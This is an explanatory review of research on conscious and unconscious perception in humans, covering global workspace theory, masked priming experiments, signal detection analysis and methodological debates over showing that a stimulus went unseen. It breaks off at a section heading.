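# Conscious and unconscious representations: how their effects on belief, report and action differ

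## What separates conscious from unconscious representations, and what the workspace theory predicts

In psychology and neuroscience, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and can affect later processing. Some representations are conscious. For example, a driver who sees a red light can say so, remember it and brake because of it. Others are unconscious, and influence what the brain does next even though the person denies having noticed anything. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the two in healthy volunteers and in patients with brain damage. They want to know what each kind causes, called its downstream effects in this literature, and whether the difference shows what consciousness is.

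### The same word, seen and unseen

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) flashed words for 29 milliseconds inside a continuous stream of random shapes and blank screens. People could read a word when blank screens came just before and after it. Putting the shapes there instead made the word invisible, an effect psychologists call masking.

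The 27 participants detected 90.2% of the words between blanks and correctly named 88.9% of those. They detected 0.7% of the masked words, barely more than the 0.2% of trials on which they reported a word when there was none, and they named only one masked word in the whole experiment. Afterwards they went through a list at their own pace and picked out the words they remembered. They recognised 85.9% of the visible words and 7.1% of the masked ones, but also picked out 6.0% of words that had never appeared. Even when the experimenters told them that the stream hid a word and offered two candidates, they chose correctly 52.9% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

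The masked words still affected participants' responses. In a second experiment, a masked word came just before a clearly visible one, and participants pressed a button to classify the visible word as natural or man-made. They responded faster when the two words were the same, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case. This is priming, a change in the response to one stimulus caused by an earlier one. Since "radio" and "RADIO" look different, the brain must have identified the masked word's letters, not just its shape.

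Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, found a similarly large difference between visible and masked words in ten patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The patients sorted the words by emotional tone, and the researchers measured how well they told the categories apart using d′, which is zero for pure guessing. The average d′ was 2.24 for visible words and 0.02 for masked ones.

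In these comparisons, the word and its duration stay fixed, but its surroundings change, and masking greatly reduces the brain's response to the word. Some apparent effects of consciousness could therefore be due to a stronger signal. One remedy is to show a stimulus at the threshold of visibility, keep everything about it constant, and sort the trials by whether the viewer reported seeing it.

### What "conscious" means here

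Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that the word "consciousness" conflates two different things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to see red or have a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. He defines a state as access-conscious if its content is ready to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. He does not treat guiding speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that a chimpanzee could have access-conscious states.

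The word "rationally" in that definition excludes blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have this condition: they say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there. The information clearly influences their responses, but Block does not count this as access, because a patient who says "vertical" only when pushed to guess cannot use the line's orientation as a reason for anything, at least until he hears his own answer. Block acknowledges that he chose the definition to suit his argument, and says that access comes in degrees and kinds.

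Block gives an example of how a person might experience something without having access to it. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. In Block's view, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Others would say that the person did not experience the drill before noon, and no report given at noon can settle which view is right.

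Conscious access is the event by which a content becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) use "consciousness" in this sense unless they say otherwise, and add that access can happen without any outward report.

### Measuring belief, report and action

Report is the easiest of the three to record, because participants can say what they saw, press a key or rate how visible it was. A recent experiment shows how much the results depend on which report the researcher asks for. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) showed participants a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds, masked it, and played a spoken word through headphones about a fifth of a second after the written word vanished. The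 spoken word was either related to the hidden one ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated. In the first version of the task, participants named the hidden word aloud, guessing if necessary, judged whether it was in upper or lower case, and rated its visibility on a nine-point scale. On 11% of trials there was no written word, so the researchers could measure how well people told presence from absence.

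A related spoken word made people better at detecting and naming the earlier written word, but it did not enable them to report the word's case or its position on the screen. People gained the word's identity without its appearance, so whether they saw it had no single answer. Because a related cue might just help people guess the word, the improvement in detection is stronger evidence than the improvement in naming.

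Belief is harder to measure. Experimenters ask people for a judgement, such as whether a word appeared or which way a stimulus tilted, and ask how sure they are. They treat the two answers together as a measure of what the person takes to be true. Confidence ratings add information that accuracy doesn't, because two people may be right equally often while only one of them can tell answers they knew from lucky guesses. Researchers call judging one's own performance metacognition, and they have statistics for comparing it between people after allowing for differences in accuracy.

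The most important distinction between actions is whether the person was prompted or acted on their own initiative. A patient who points correctly at an unseen light when told to point shows that the light affects movement. Pointing at it unasked would also show that the patient can start an action in response to it, but most experiments on unseen stimuli test only prompted actions.

### Baars's contrastive method

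The psychologist Bernard Baars turned comparisons like the masked-word experiment into a general method. He argues that science can study something only by comparing its presence with its absence, just as physicists could make progress with atmospheric pressure once they realised that it varied. In *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997), he proposes collecting pairs of closely matched events, one conscious and one not, and requiring a theory to explain all the pairs at once.

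Some of his pairs can be observed outside a laboratory. A person who says a word inwardly and lets it fade can still recall it about ten seconds later, so the word must have survived in some unconscious form in the meantime. Someone reading the word "focus" in a sentence treats it as a noun without consciously labelling it as one. "Set" brings one meaning to mind after "tennis" and another after "jet", while its other meanings do not come to mind.

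Comparing seen with unseen trials reveals differences but doesn't show which of them matter. Rimsky Robert and colleagues point out that the comparison picks up everything that goes along with seeing, including earlier events that only made seeing more likely. They note that different studies have now linked conscious perception to every stage of processing, and even to brain activity before the stimulus appears. Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist who works on metacognition, raises another problem in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a paper in which proponents of five theories each state their case. People usually perform better on stimuli they see, so unless an experiment equalises performance, nobody can tell whether an effect comes from awareness or from better information.

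### Global workspace theory, step by step

Baars's theory starts from the question of why such a vast system as the brain has such a small conscious part. The brain runs a huge number of specialised processes in parallel, such as those that recognise faces, parse grammar and keep the body upright. But consciousness is narrow. People cannot follow two stories at once, one in each ear, and can keep only about seven unrelated items in mind.

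Baars answers that the narrow part serves as a meeting place. The specialised processes work unconsciously, and their results compete for a limited space, the global workspace. Attention helps to decide which results get in. The workspace then sends that content to all the processes, a step Baars calls broadcasting. Memory systems store it, language systems find words for it, and motor systems prepare a response. These systems also work unconsciously, which is why people can answer "what is your mother's maiden name?" without knowing how they found the name.

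Baars compares the workspace to a theatre, with a spotlight on the stage and an audience in the dark. The audience consists of many unconscious specialists, none of which watches the show as a person would. This is his answer to the objection that the theatre needs a single spot in the brain where everything comes together for an inner viewer to watch. He agrees that no such spot exists.

According to workspace theory, an unconscious representation may affect processing many steps downstream, but only along existing pathways. A conscious one can also reach processes that have no direct connection with the process that produced it.

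### From theatre to neurons

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, with Michel Kerszberg, proposed a neural version of the theory in 1998. They proposed that certain neurons with long-range connections, especially common in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, link the specialised areas to one another. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, then set out what this implies for experiments.

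In the workspace theory, a stimulus first sends a wave of activity through the sensory areas. If that activity is strong enough and lasts long enough, it excites the workspace neurons, which send signals back and boost the areas that excited them. This loop sustains the activity after the stimulus has gone. Researchers later called this sudden step ignition. In a small simulation, Dehaene and Naccache gave a chain of model processors a brief input. Activity passed down the whole chain but activated the workspace only briefly. A slightly longer input produced lasting activity across the whole network. A masked word would resemble the brief input, in that its activity could affect the processing of meaning and even the preparation of a movement before it fades.

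Some information can never enter the workspace. The brain locates sounds partly by the difference between their arrival times at the two ears, and it encodes that difference in the lengths of nerve connections. People hear where a sound comes from, but they have no access to the wiring. Other information is carried by active firing, but in circuits without two-way connections to the workspace, such as the brainstem circuits that regulate blood pressure.

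The complexity of a computation does not determine whether it requires consciousness. Recognising a face takes a great deal of processing but can happen without attention. Subtracting 8 from 21 is much simpler, yet it takes conscious effort because most people have no established process for doing it automatically.

Dehaene and Naccache also make a stronger claim, that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Experiments on downstream effects can support the claim about availability without establishing the stronger claim. Block had already warned against inferring a function of experience from an obvious function of access.

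### Three abilities that may need consciousness

In their 2001 paper, Dehaene and Naccache discuss both what unconscious processing can do and where it stops. They name three abilities that seem to require consciousness, and describe this part of their argument as more speculative than the rest.

The workspace theory predicts that information must be conscious to be held actively over time. The effect of a masked prime usually disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. Experiments on reaching show something similar. In certain visual illusions, two objects of equal size look unequal, but a person who quickly reaches for one opens the fingers to nearly the right width. After a short delay, the grip begins to follow the illusion, so the accurate information, which the person never had consciously, seems to have been lost. The prediction covers only active representations, since Dehaene and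 Naccache allow that an unseen stimulus may leave a lasting trace in the connections between neurons. Later recordings complicate the prediction further. According to Mashour and colleagues, unseen stimuli sometimes evoke brain activity that lasts more than a second, though it dies away slowly and never ignites.

Workspace theory also predicts that combining mental operations in a new way requires consciousness. Philip Merikle, Steve Joordens and Jennifer Stolz showed people the word GREEN or RED, then asked them to name the colour of a string of characters, which was also green or red. People are normally slower when the word and the colour don't match. In this experiment they didn't match on three-quarters of the trials, so someone who read RED could expect green. People who could see the word learned to do this and became faster on mismatches than on matches. When masking hid the word,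 they were still slower on mismatches.

The remaining ability is starting an intentional action spontaneously. Blindsight patients can point to objects they say they cannot see, but Dehaene and Naccache maintain that these patients never begin to act on such objects unprompted. In a well-known example, a thirsty patient ignores a glass of water in the blind field. Block calls this poetic licence, because these patients probably cannot make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass. If the information is too poor to act on, that might explain the patient's inaction without any appeal to consciousness. But Dehaene and Naccache note that some patients point as accurately as people with normal sight.

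Workspace theorists count verbal report as one kind of intentional action. This risks making the argument circular, because researchers also use report to decide which representations were conscious. It is nearly true by definition that people don't report unseen words, but it would be a discovery if those words also failed to support a new strategy or survive a delay.

### Subliminal, preconscious, conscious

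*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) classifies stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, using the strength of the stimulus and whether attention is on it. A subliminal stimulus is too weak, or too disrupted by masks, to be seen even by someone attending to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough to be seen but is missed because the person is attending to something else. For example, people absorbed in a demanding visual task can miss a shape that stays in front of them for 700 milliseconds.

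| State | Stimulus | Attention | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, unattended | weak or interrupted | elsewhere | little or no priming, no report |
| Subliminal, attended | weak or interrupted | on the stimulus | brief priming, which can extend to meaning; no report |
| Preconscious | strong | elsewhere | priming at several levels; no report while attention stays elsewhere |
| Conscious | strong | on the stimulus | report, holding in mind at will, intentional action |

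The table implies that removing the masks is not enough to make a stimulus conscious, since the viewer may be attending to something else. Dehaene and colleagues think some brain imaging results conflict because experimenters have assumed otherwise. They also hold that attention can strengthen the effects of a stimulus that remains unseen, so attending to a stimulus cannot be the same as being conscious of it.

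The preconscious row is the one researchers disagree about. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suggest that people may already experience such stimuli and just not report them. Both sides can accept the same behavioural data, because both expect these stimuli to cause priming even when people don't report them.

### Availability and self-monitoring

In 2017 Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider divided consciousness into two kinds of computation. In the first, C1, the system selects a piece of information and makes it globally available. In the second, C2, or self-monitoring, the system represents its own states and so can detect, for instance, that it has made an error or lacks an answer. They used the label C0 for all processing that involves neither.

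In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene illustrates global availability with a fuel warning light. The car's electronics register that the tank is low, but the information stays in one module. Once a driver notices the light, the information is available for changing the route, telling a passenger or remembering a cheap garage. Doubting whether the light is working properly would also require self-monitoring.

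The split matters for experiments because a person might use a content in many ways while judging poorly how reliable it is. A study of confidence and a study of reasoning may therefore not test the same thing.

### What rival theories expect

Other theories place the difference elsewhere, and so expect consciousness to change different things. The proponents state their positions in Mudrik and colleagues.

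- **Recurrent processing theory.** Lamme holds that signals passing back and forth within the visual areas are enough for experience. Consciousness should change how features are grouped into one scene, while report and memory depend on a further, wider exchange.
- **Higher-order theories.** A state becomes conscious when the system in some way monitors or represents that state. Unmonitored states may still guide accurate behaviour and may even be widely broadcast, so the telltale change should appear in confidence and in the sense of having seen something, with accuracy held equal.
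- **Integrated information theory.** An experience is a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, and is not a function or a computation. No particular ability has to follow from it, and much thinking could go on without it.

The workspace theory is the only one that identifies consciousness with wide availability, so experiments on downstream effects could count against it more than against any other theory.

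### Predictions that experiments can test

Put as claims that could turn out false, the workspace theory's main expectations about behaviour are these:

1. An unseen stimulus can pass through any well-practised chain of processing, up to its meaning and the preparation of a movement.
2. A conscious instruction can send unseen stimuli down a new route. If people have agreed to press right for numbers above five, a masked nine should prepare the right hand.
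3. An unseen stimulus cannot choose the route. People should be unable to follow a masked cue that tells them which task to do next.
4. Without conscious access, an active representation fades quickly. With it, people can keep the content in mind at will.
5. The workspace takes one content at a time, so a second must wait or be lost. Dehaene says in Mudrik and colleagues that evidence of two incompatible conscious contents at the same moment would challenge the theory.
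6. Access can come well after the stimulus. The late spoken cue that helped people detect a masked word fits this, although higher-order theories can accommodate it too.

The third prediction has been challenged most by the evidence. Dehaene and Naccache wrote that such control by an unseen stimulus should be impossible, and noted that nobody had yet tested this explicitly. Simon van Gaal has since found that unseen stimuli can influence how people switch tasks, hold back responses and adjust after conflict. Dehaene now describes this part of the theory as controversial. He replies that the effects are minuscule, and that a small, brief burst of prefrontal activity, a failed ignition, can explain them. He may be right, but the prediction is now that such control is limited rather than impossible, and experiments can't refute it until someone specifies the limit.

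## How researchers show that a stimulus was not consciously seen

Every claim about what unconscious representations do depends on people not having consciously seen the stimulus. Suppose a hidden word makes people respond ten milliseconds faster to the next word. If some participants glimpsed the hidden word on some trials, those trials could account for the whole effect, and the experiment would show only that seeing a word speeds up the response to the next one.

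It is hard to show that a stimulus was not consciously seen, partly because researchers must establish that awareness was absent. The stimulus must also remain strong enough to have an effect. According to Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, experimenters who suppress a stimulus too strongly may find no effect and wrongly conclude that unconscious processing is weak.

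### Four ways to hide a stimulus

Masking, the method in Dehaene's word experiments, allows exact timing and hundreds of trials per person. In metacontrast masking, the mask appears shortly after the stimulus and fits closely around its outline. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, note that with the same stimuli, one observer may be guessing while another gets nearly everything right. A longer delay before the mask also helps some people and hinders others, so no single setting hides a stimulus equally well from everyone.

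In continuous flash suppression, the experimenter shows an image to one eye and flashes changing, high-contrast patterns to the other. The patterns dominate what the person sees, and the image can stay invisible for seconds, much longer than a masked word does. But suppression may be incomplete, so someone who cannot make out a face may still notice a patch of hair or an eye.

Researchers can leave a stimulus in plain view but direct participants' attention elsewhere. Participants concentrate on a demanding task, such as judging which arm of a cross is longer, and an unexpected shape appears while they do it. Many later say they didn't notice the shape, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The method's weakness is that people start looking for the shape once an experimenter has asked about it, so each person may provide only one useful trial.

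The attentional blink also depends on attention, but researchers can test it over many trials. Letters or pictures flash by at about ten per second, and the participant looks for two targets. People often miss the second target if it comes roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the first.

Masks and flashing patterns mostly produce what Dehaene calls subliminal stimuli, while inattention and the attentional blink produce preconscious ones. The same stimulus may therefore have different effects depending on how it is hidden.

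### Asking people and testing them

In a subjective measure, researchers ask people what they experienced. Many use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Others ask how confident people are, or have them bet on their answers. In an objective measure, researchers ask a question with a right answer, such as whether an arrow pointed left or right, and have people guess if they don't know. If people do no better than chance over many trials, the researchers conclude that they did not see the arrow's direction.

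The two measures have given different results since the first experiments. In 1884 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger and rate their experience from 0 to 3. People chose correctly more often than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. According to *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), psychologists took such results as proof of unconscious perception until 1960, when Charles Eriksen objected that a report of seeing nothing might reflect a person's caution rather than their experience. Many researchers then switched to objective tests, though not always strict ones. In his influential studies of masked words, Anthony Marcel counted people as unaware if they scored below 60%, when chance was 50%. Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle applied a stricter standard and could not replicate his findings.

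Objective tests can overestimate or underestimate awareness. If unconscious information can guide guesses, the tests will count some unconscious perception as awareness. A question that is too hard causes the opposite error. Someone asked whether a masked face was male or female, for example, may perform at chance despite having seen the eyes. Participants who can hardly see anything also get bored and stop trying, which lowers their scores.

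### A worked example of sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory shows how the two measures can disagree even when they draw on the same information. It assumes that a viewer always has some internal evidence that a stimulus is present, and that the amount varies randomly. Say the evidence averages 0 when the screen is blank and 1 when a stimulus appears, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.

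To answer "did you see anything?", the viewer also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence that is enough for a "yes". An unbiased viewer would set it halfway between the averages, at 0.5. A cautious viewer might set it 1.5 standard deviations higher, at 2, and would then answer "yes" on about 16% of trials with a stimulus and about 2% of trials with a blank screen.

Now give the same viewer two intervals, one of which contains the stimulus, and ask which one it was. The viewer can pick whichever interval gave more evidence and needs no criterion. The difference in evidence between the two intervals averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct choice is

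Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. A person who reports seeing the stimulus 16% of the time is therefore right on 76% of forced choices. Even if the researcher keeps only the trials where the evidence stayed below 2 in both intervals, so that the viewer would have said "nothing" twice, about 73% of the choices are correct.

Researchers can work backwards from the "yes" and "no" answers if they include trials with no stimulus. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.02) about −2. Then

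d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = −1 − (−2) = 1

criterion = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)] = −½ (−1 − 2) = 1.5

The 16% hit rate means little without blank trials, because someone who could not detect the stimulus at all but said "yes" at random on 16% of trials would produce the same rate.

### Two readings of the same result

This viewer may have perceived the stimulus unconsciously on most trials, so that the information guided the choice without producing any experience. Or the viewer may have had a faint experience each time and not thought it worth calling "seeing". The theory cannot be used to tell which is right, because it represents evidence only as a quantity and does not specify whether a small amount of it produces any experience.

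The philosopher Ian Phillips favours weak experience as an explanation of many such results, including blindsight. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau reply that the criterion may be part of perception itself rather than the decision about what to say. If so, evidence below the criterion produces no experience, and a person who reports seeing nothing is right. This uncertainty also affects brain recordings, because moving the criterion changes which trials researchers label as seen.

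Some recent results make the disagreement between the measures look smaller. Jimenez and colleagues describe an experiment by Antonio Prieto and others that collected both a report and a forced choice about a masked prime on every trial. When converted to d′, the two measures were similar and strongly correlated. The worked example predicts this, because its reports and forced choices both give a d′ of 1. But the result does not favour either reading, because converting to d′ removes the criterion, which is what the two sides disagree about.

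### The trap of selecting "unaware" people afterwards

Researchers rarely manage to keep every participant's score on an awareness test at chance. They commonly drop those who score too high and analyse the rest. In 2017 the psychologist David Shanks showed with simulations that this can make an unconscious effect appear where none exists.

The cause is regression to the mean. Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo (2021), in *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, illustrate it with food additives. Suppose the additives' true toxicity averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the measuring equipment adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The five additives that measure lowest will have an average measured toxicity of about 36.4, but their true average is about 39.1. Some of them are in the bottom five because the equipment happened to read low, so a second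 measurement would be higher on average.

The same thing happens with people in a priming experiment:

1. Each person's awareness score combines true ability with luck.
2. A cut-off keeps people with low scores, including some who can see the prime but were unlucky on the test.
3. Their bad luck on the awareness test does not reduce their priming, which still benefits from what they saw.
4. The supposedly unaware group therefore shows priming on average, even if unseen primes do nothing.

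Shanks and colleagues give a real example of such selection. Theresa Wildegger and others tested whether a briefly shown line speeds people's responses to a second line at the same angle. Five of the 20 participants identified the first line better than chance, so the researchers excluded them. The remaining 15 showed a priming effect of 6 milliseconds, which the researchers took to be unconscious. But some of the 15 may have been able to see the first line too.

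How often this happens depends on the length of the awareness test. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, calculated how many trials a standard test needs to have a 90% chance of detecting that someone can see the stimulus. It needs 23 trials if the person is right 80% of the time, 213 if they are right 60% of the time, and 866 if they are right 55% of the time. In 12 studies they reanalysed, the awareness tests averaged about 82 trials. At that length, a person with a true accuracy of 60% would pass as unaware more than 40% of the time.

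Critics had also pointed out that awareness tests are unreliable, meaning that a person's score on half the trials poorly predicts their score on the other half. Yaron and colleagues confirmed this, finding that only four of 18 experiments reached the usual standard of reliability. They add that successfully hiding the stimulus should also produce low reliability, because if nobody can see it, people's scores differ only by luck, which does not carry over from one half of the test to the other.

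They therefore designed a test that does not depend on reliability. They first identify people who are almost certainly unaware and shuffle the labels on those people's trials, which removes any real priming. They leave everyone else's priming unchanged. They then redraw each person's awareness score at random, allowing for the number of trials, so that some aware people fall below the cut-off by chance. They repeat this 1,000 times to see how much apparent priming would result from misclassification alone. A real effect should exceed 95% of those values.

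Yaron and colleagues applied the test to 19 sets of data. Researchers had reported an unconscious effect in five of them, and the test detected two of those effects. The other three may still be genuine, because in simulations where every participant was unaware and did 200 awareness trials, the test detected a small real effect only about 70% of the time, and it did worse with fewer trials. But those three results cannot support a claim about unconscious processing until someone rules out misclassification.

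### Selecting trials instead of people

Other researchers keep all the participants but analyse only the trials that participants rated "no experience". Schmidt and colleagues object to this as well. In one of their laboratory's experiments, participants identified a masked prime correctly on 59% of the trials with the lowest rating, 93% of those with the highest, and 69% of all trials, which is a d′ of about 1. Selecting the trials with the lowest rating made participants seem barely able to tell the primes apart, although they could do so fairly well across all trials with the same display.

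According to signal detection theory, when people judge whether an arrow points left or right, their evidence ranges from strongly left to strongly right, and they give the lowest rating when it falls near the middle. Some evidence will fall there by chance even if the arrow is usually easy to see. A set of low ratings therefore does not show that the display hid the arrow.

This is a good objection to calling the display invisible, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that people had no experience on those particular trials. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, trials with the same stimulus differ only by random noise, whereas a workspace theorist would say that some of those trials ended in conscious access and others did not.

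### Comparing priming with guessing

Researchers can make another mistake even without any selection. In a typical study, masked primes speed people's responses by a statistically significant amount, and in a separate test people identify the primes not significantly better than chance. The researchers conclude that the primes affected response speed more than they affected identification. Sascha Meyen and colleagues argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow, because one result can be significant and the other not, even when the two effects are equally large.

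If a priming effect is 10 milliseconds and individual response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, so d′ = 0.1. Someone who saw only the response times and called every fast one a match between prime and target would be right 52% of the time. If participants can also identify the primes directly with 52% accuracy, both tasks reveal the same small amount of information about the prime.

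Suppose a study tests 20 participants, using the average numbers of trials from the reanalysed studies, about 335 for priming and 82 for awareness. If we ignore differences between people, the priming effect is about four standard errors above zero, which is highly significant. Performance on the awareness test is about 1.6 standard errors above chance, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The researchers would report priming without awareness, even though participants identified the primes at least as accurately as one could from their response times.

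Researchers can address this problem by expressing the priming and awareness results on one scale and checking that priming is larger. Stockart and colleagues list several studies that did this and found no difference, and one that was inconclusive. Longer awareness tests also tend to find some awareness. When Meyen and colleagues repeated Dehaene and colleagues' well-known 1998 experiment on subliminal priming, people identified the primes better than chance.

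These results do not show that conscious perception caused the priming. To compare response times with guesses, researchers usually divide the times into fast and slow, which discards information and could hide a real advantage for priming. Schmidt and colleagues recommend calculating d′ from the full distributions of response times instead. Still, a significant priming effect and a nonsignificant guessing result are not enough to show that priming was unconscious, and much of the older evidence relies on that argument.

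### Designs that allow some awareness

Researchers can also find evidence of unconscious processing without proving zero awareness. In some metacontrast experiments, lengthening the delay between prime and mask makes people worse at identifying the prime but increases its effect on their responses. Researchers call this a double dissociation. If the same conscious information drove both identification and priming, and more of it always increased both, they could not change in opposite directions. The argument holds even if people see the prime on some trials.

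However, Shanks and colleagues write that psychologists have largely abandoned inferences from dissociations, because models with a single underlying process can often produce the same dissociations. The method has also worked mainly with simple shapes and fast responses, so researchers have learned little from it about whether unseen words can affect reasoning or memory.

Ziv Peremen and Dominique Lamy suspect that the double dissociation arises because people attend to the target when researchers measure priming and to the prime when they measure awareness. They would rather take both measurements on the same trial. When Melanie Biafora and Thomas Schmidt had people respond to the target, identify the prime and rate its visibility on the same trial, people's first response slowed by 160 milliseconds, and priming fell with longer delays instead of rising. Schmidt and colleagues conclude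 that the extra tasks disrupt the process under study. But Peremen and Lamy would also expect the double dissociation to disappear if attention were the same for both measurements, so the result does not settle who is right.

### The 2025 consensus article

Stockart and 31 co-authors, who hold a wide range of theories, tried to agree on how to do experiments on unconscious processing. For practical purposes, they define conscious processing as "having a reportable experience of the critical content of the ...". The critical content is whatever is supposed to cause the effect, such as a whole face or only its expression. The definition leaves open whether people can have experiences they cannot report. Under this definition, processing does not count as unconscious when people see a stimulus clearly but do not realise that it influenced them.

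The group met three times to discuss and vote, and kept only recommendations that at least two-thirds supported. A final vote measured the co-authors' agreement with the finished text. The result was ten recommendations and nine unresolved issues. Stockart and colleagues warn against reading the votes as the view of the whole field. Two participants in the meetings, Megan Peters and Matthias Michel, withdrew as authors.

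| Recommendation | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use both subjective and objective measures | Each can miss something | When they disagree, no neutral rule says which to believe |
| Ask about the feature that causes the effect | Other questions may be too easy or too hard | People may confuse the prime with the visible target |
| Use the Perceptual Awareness Scale | Its labels come from people's own descriptions | It still depends on each person's criterion |
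| Measure awareness on every trial, where possible | Awareness varies from moment to moment | The extra questions can change the effect |
| Include trials without the stimulus | They reveal false alarms and allow researchers to calculate d′ | Dropping people with many false alarms leaves the cautious ones |
| Do not count a "brief glimpse" as unaware | The person saw something | The person may not have seen the relevant feature |

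The group also recommends giving the awareness test enough trials, checking whether misclassification could explain a result, and stating exactly what people were supposedly unaware of. The preference for the Perceptual Awareness Scale had 78% support, and the rule about brief glimpses had 85%.

The group did not agree on some of the most important choices, including whether to keep stimuli always below the threshold of awareness or to present them near it and sort the trials by what participants report. They also did not agree on whether researchers should look for double dissociations or must show that priming exceeds direct discrimination on a common scale.

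### Phillips's reply

In *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on the article, Phillips argues that even if everyone adopted the recommendations and had excellent subjective and objective measures, the two kinds of measure would still sometimes disagree. He cites experiments with masking, continuous flash suppression and the attentional blink in which people performed above chance while reporting little or no awareness.

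For inattentional blindness, he cites a 2025 study he did with Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and Howard Egeth. Inattentional blindness experiments have often relied on reports alone, but this study also used an objective measure. People who said they had not noticed the unexpected stimulus were still sensitive to its visual features, so their failure to report it does not show that they took in nothing. This raises the same question as before, whether they experienced the stimulus faintly or perceived it unconsciously.

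Phillips thinks Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness raises a deeper problem. Lamme and workspace theorists disagree about whether experience requires access, which Lamme denies. They can therefore accept every report and forced choice in an experiment and still disagree about whether the person was conscious of the stimulus. Four researchers who co-wrote the consensus article have proposed elsewhere to redefine phenomenal and access consciousness so that awareness requires access. Phillips replies that this will not persuade anyone who denies that awareness requires access. Another commentary, *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer*, also argues that the field needs a better definition of what counts as conscious.

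Phillips is right that no measure can settle this dispute, and Stockart and colleagues concede that it is partly theoretical. But regression to the mean and short awareness tests cause errors whichever theory is true, and better methods can remove those errors. For the remaining cases, Stockart and colleagues suggest calling a stimulus "subjectively invisible" if people report no experience of it and "objectively indiscriminable" if they cannot discriminate it better than chance. In the worked example, the stimulus is subjectively invisible on most trials but never objectively indiscriminable, and both sides can accept that description.

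## What unseen stimuli do to the next response

Much of the evidence that unseen stimuli influence behaviour comes from masked priming, in which a hidden stimulus changes the response to a visible one shown a moment later. Psychologists agree that these effects exist but disagree about whether the brain registers what the hidden stimulus means.

### A single trial

Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, asked people to judge whether a visible number, the target, was larger or smaller than 5. One trial ran like this:

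1. A cross marked the centre of the screen for 420 milliseconds.
2. Seven random letters, the first mask, appeared for 67 milliseconds.
3. The prime, say a 6, took their place for 42 milliseconds.
4. Seven new letters covered it for 67 milliseconds.
5. The target, say a 9, appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person pressed a left or right button as quickly as possible.

The target arrived 109 milliseconds after the prime. A trial is congruent if both numbers require the same button, as when a 6 is followed by a 9, and incongruent if they require different buttons, as when a 4 is followed by a 9. The priming effect is how much faster people respond, on average, on congruent trials than on incongruent ones.

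### The 1998 number experiment

Zerweck and colleagues took this task from a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others. In *The neural bases of subliminal priming*, Dehaene (2003) reports that people in that experiment responded 24 milliseconds faster on congruent trials.

The researchers also looked for signs of the prime in the motor cortex. Each side of the motor cortex mainly controls the opposite hand, so a difference in activity between the two sides shows which hand the brain is preparing to move. Scalp electrodes first recorded a small bias towards the hand that matched the prime. Much stronger activity for the target's hand then overrode it. Brain scans also showed motor activity on the side that controls the hand matching the prime.

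Participants had no prior link between the number 6 and a particular hand. When the researchers swapped the buttons halfway through, primes still prepared the hand that the current instructions assigned to them. This supports the workspace theory's prediction that a conscious instruction can make unseen stimuli follow a new processing route.

When Zerweck and colleagues repeated the task, 18 students responded 11.3 milliseconds faster on congruent trials than on incongruent ones. But when the students classified the prime itself, they were right 54.1% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. People in the 1998 experiment had scored 56% and 54% on two tests of whether they could see the prime. Only six people took one test and seven the other, too few to distinguish those scores from guessing. In the new experiment, d′ was 0.27 for priming and 0.23 for direct classification,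 which was not a significant difference.

Zerweck and colleagues then varied the prime's brightness and, in another experiment, its duration, from 10 to 80 milliseconds. They found no evidence at any setting that response times revealed more about the prime than people's direct answers did. Sorting response times into only fast and slow may have hidden some priming, but the results leave open whether the information that reached the motor cortex was unconscious.

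This problem also affects brain imaging studies. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) reanalyzes 16 such studies and argues that researchers who did not directly compare brain activity with people's answers have probably overestimated both what unconscious processing can do and how many brain areas take part in it.

### Meaning or prepared responses?

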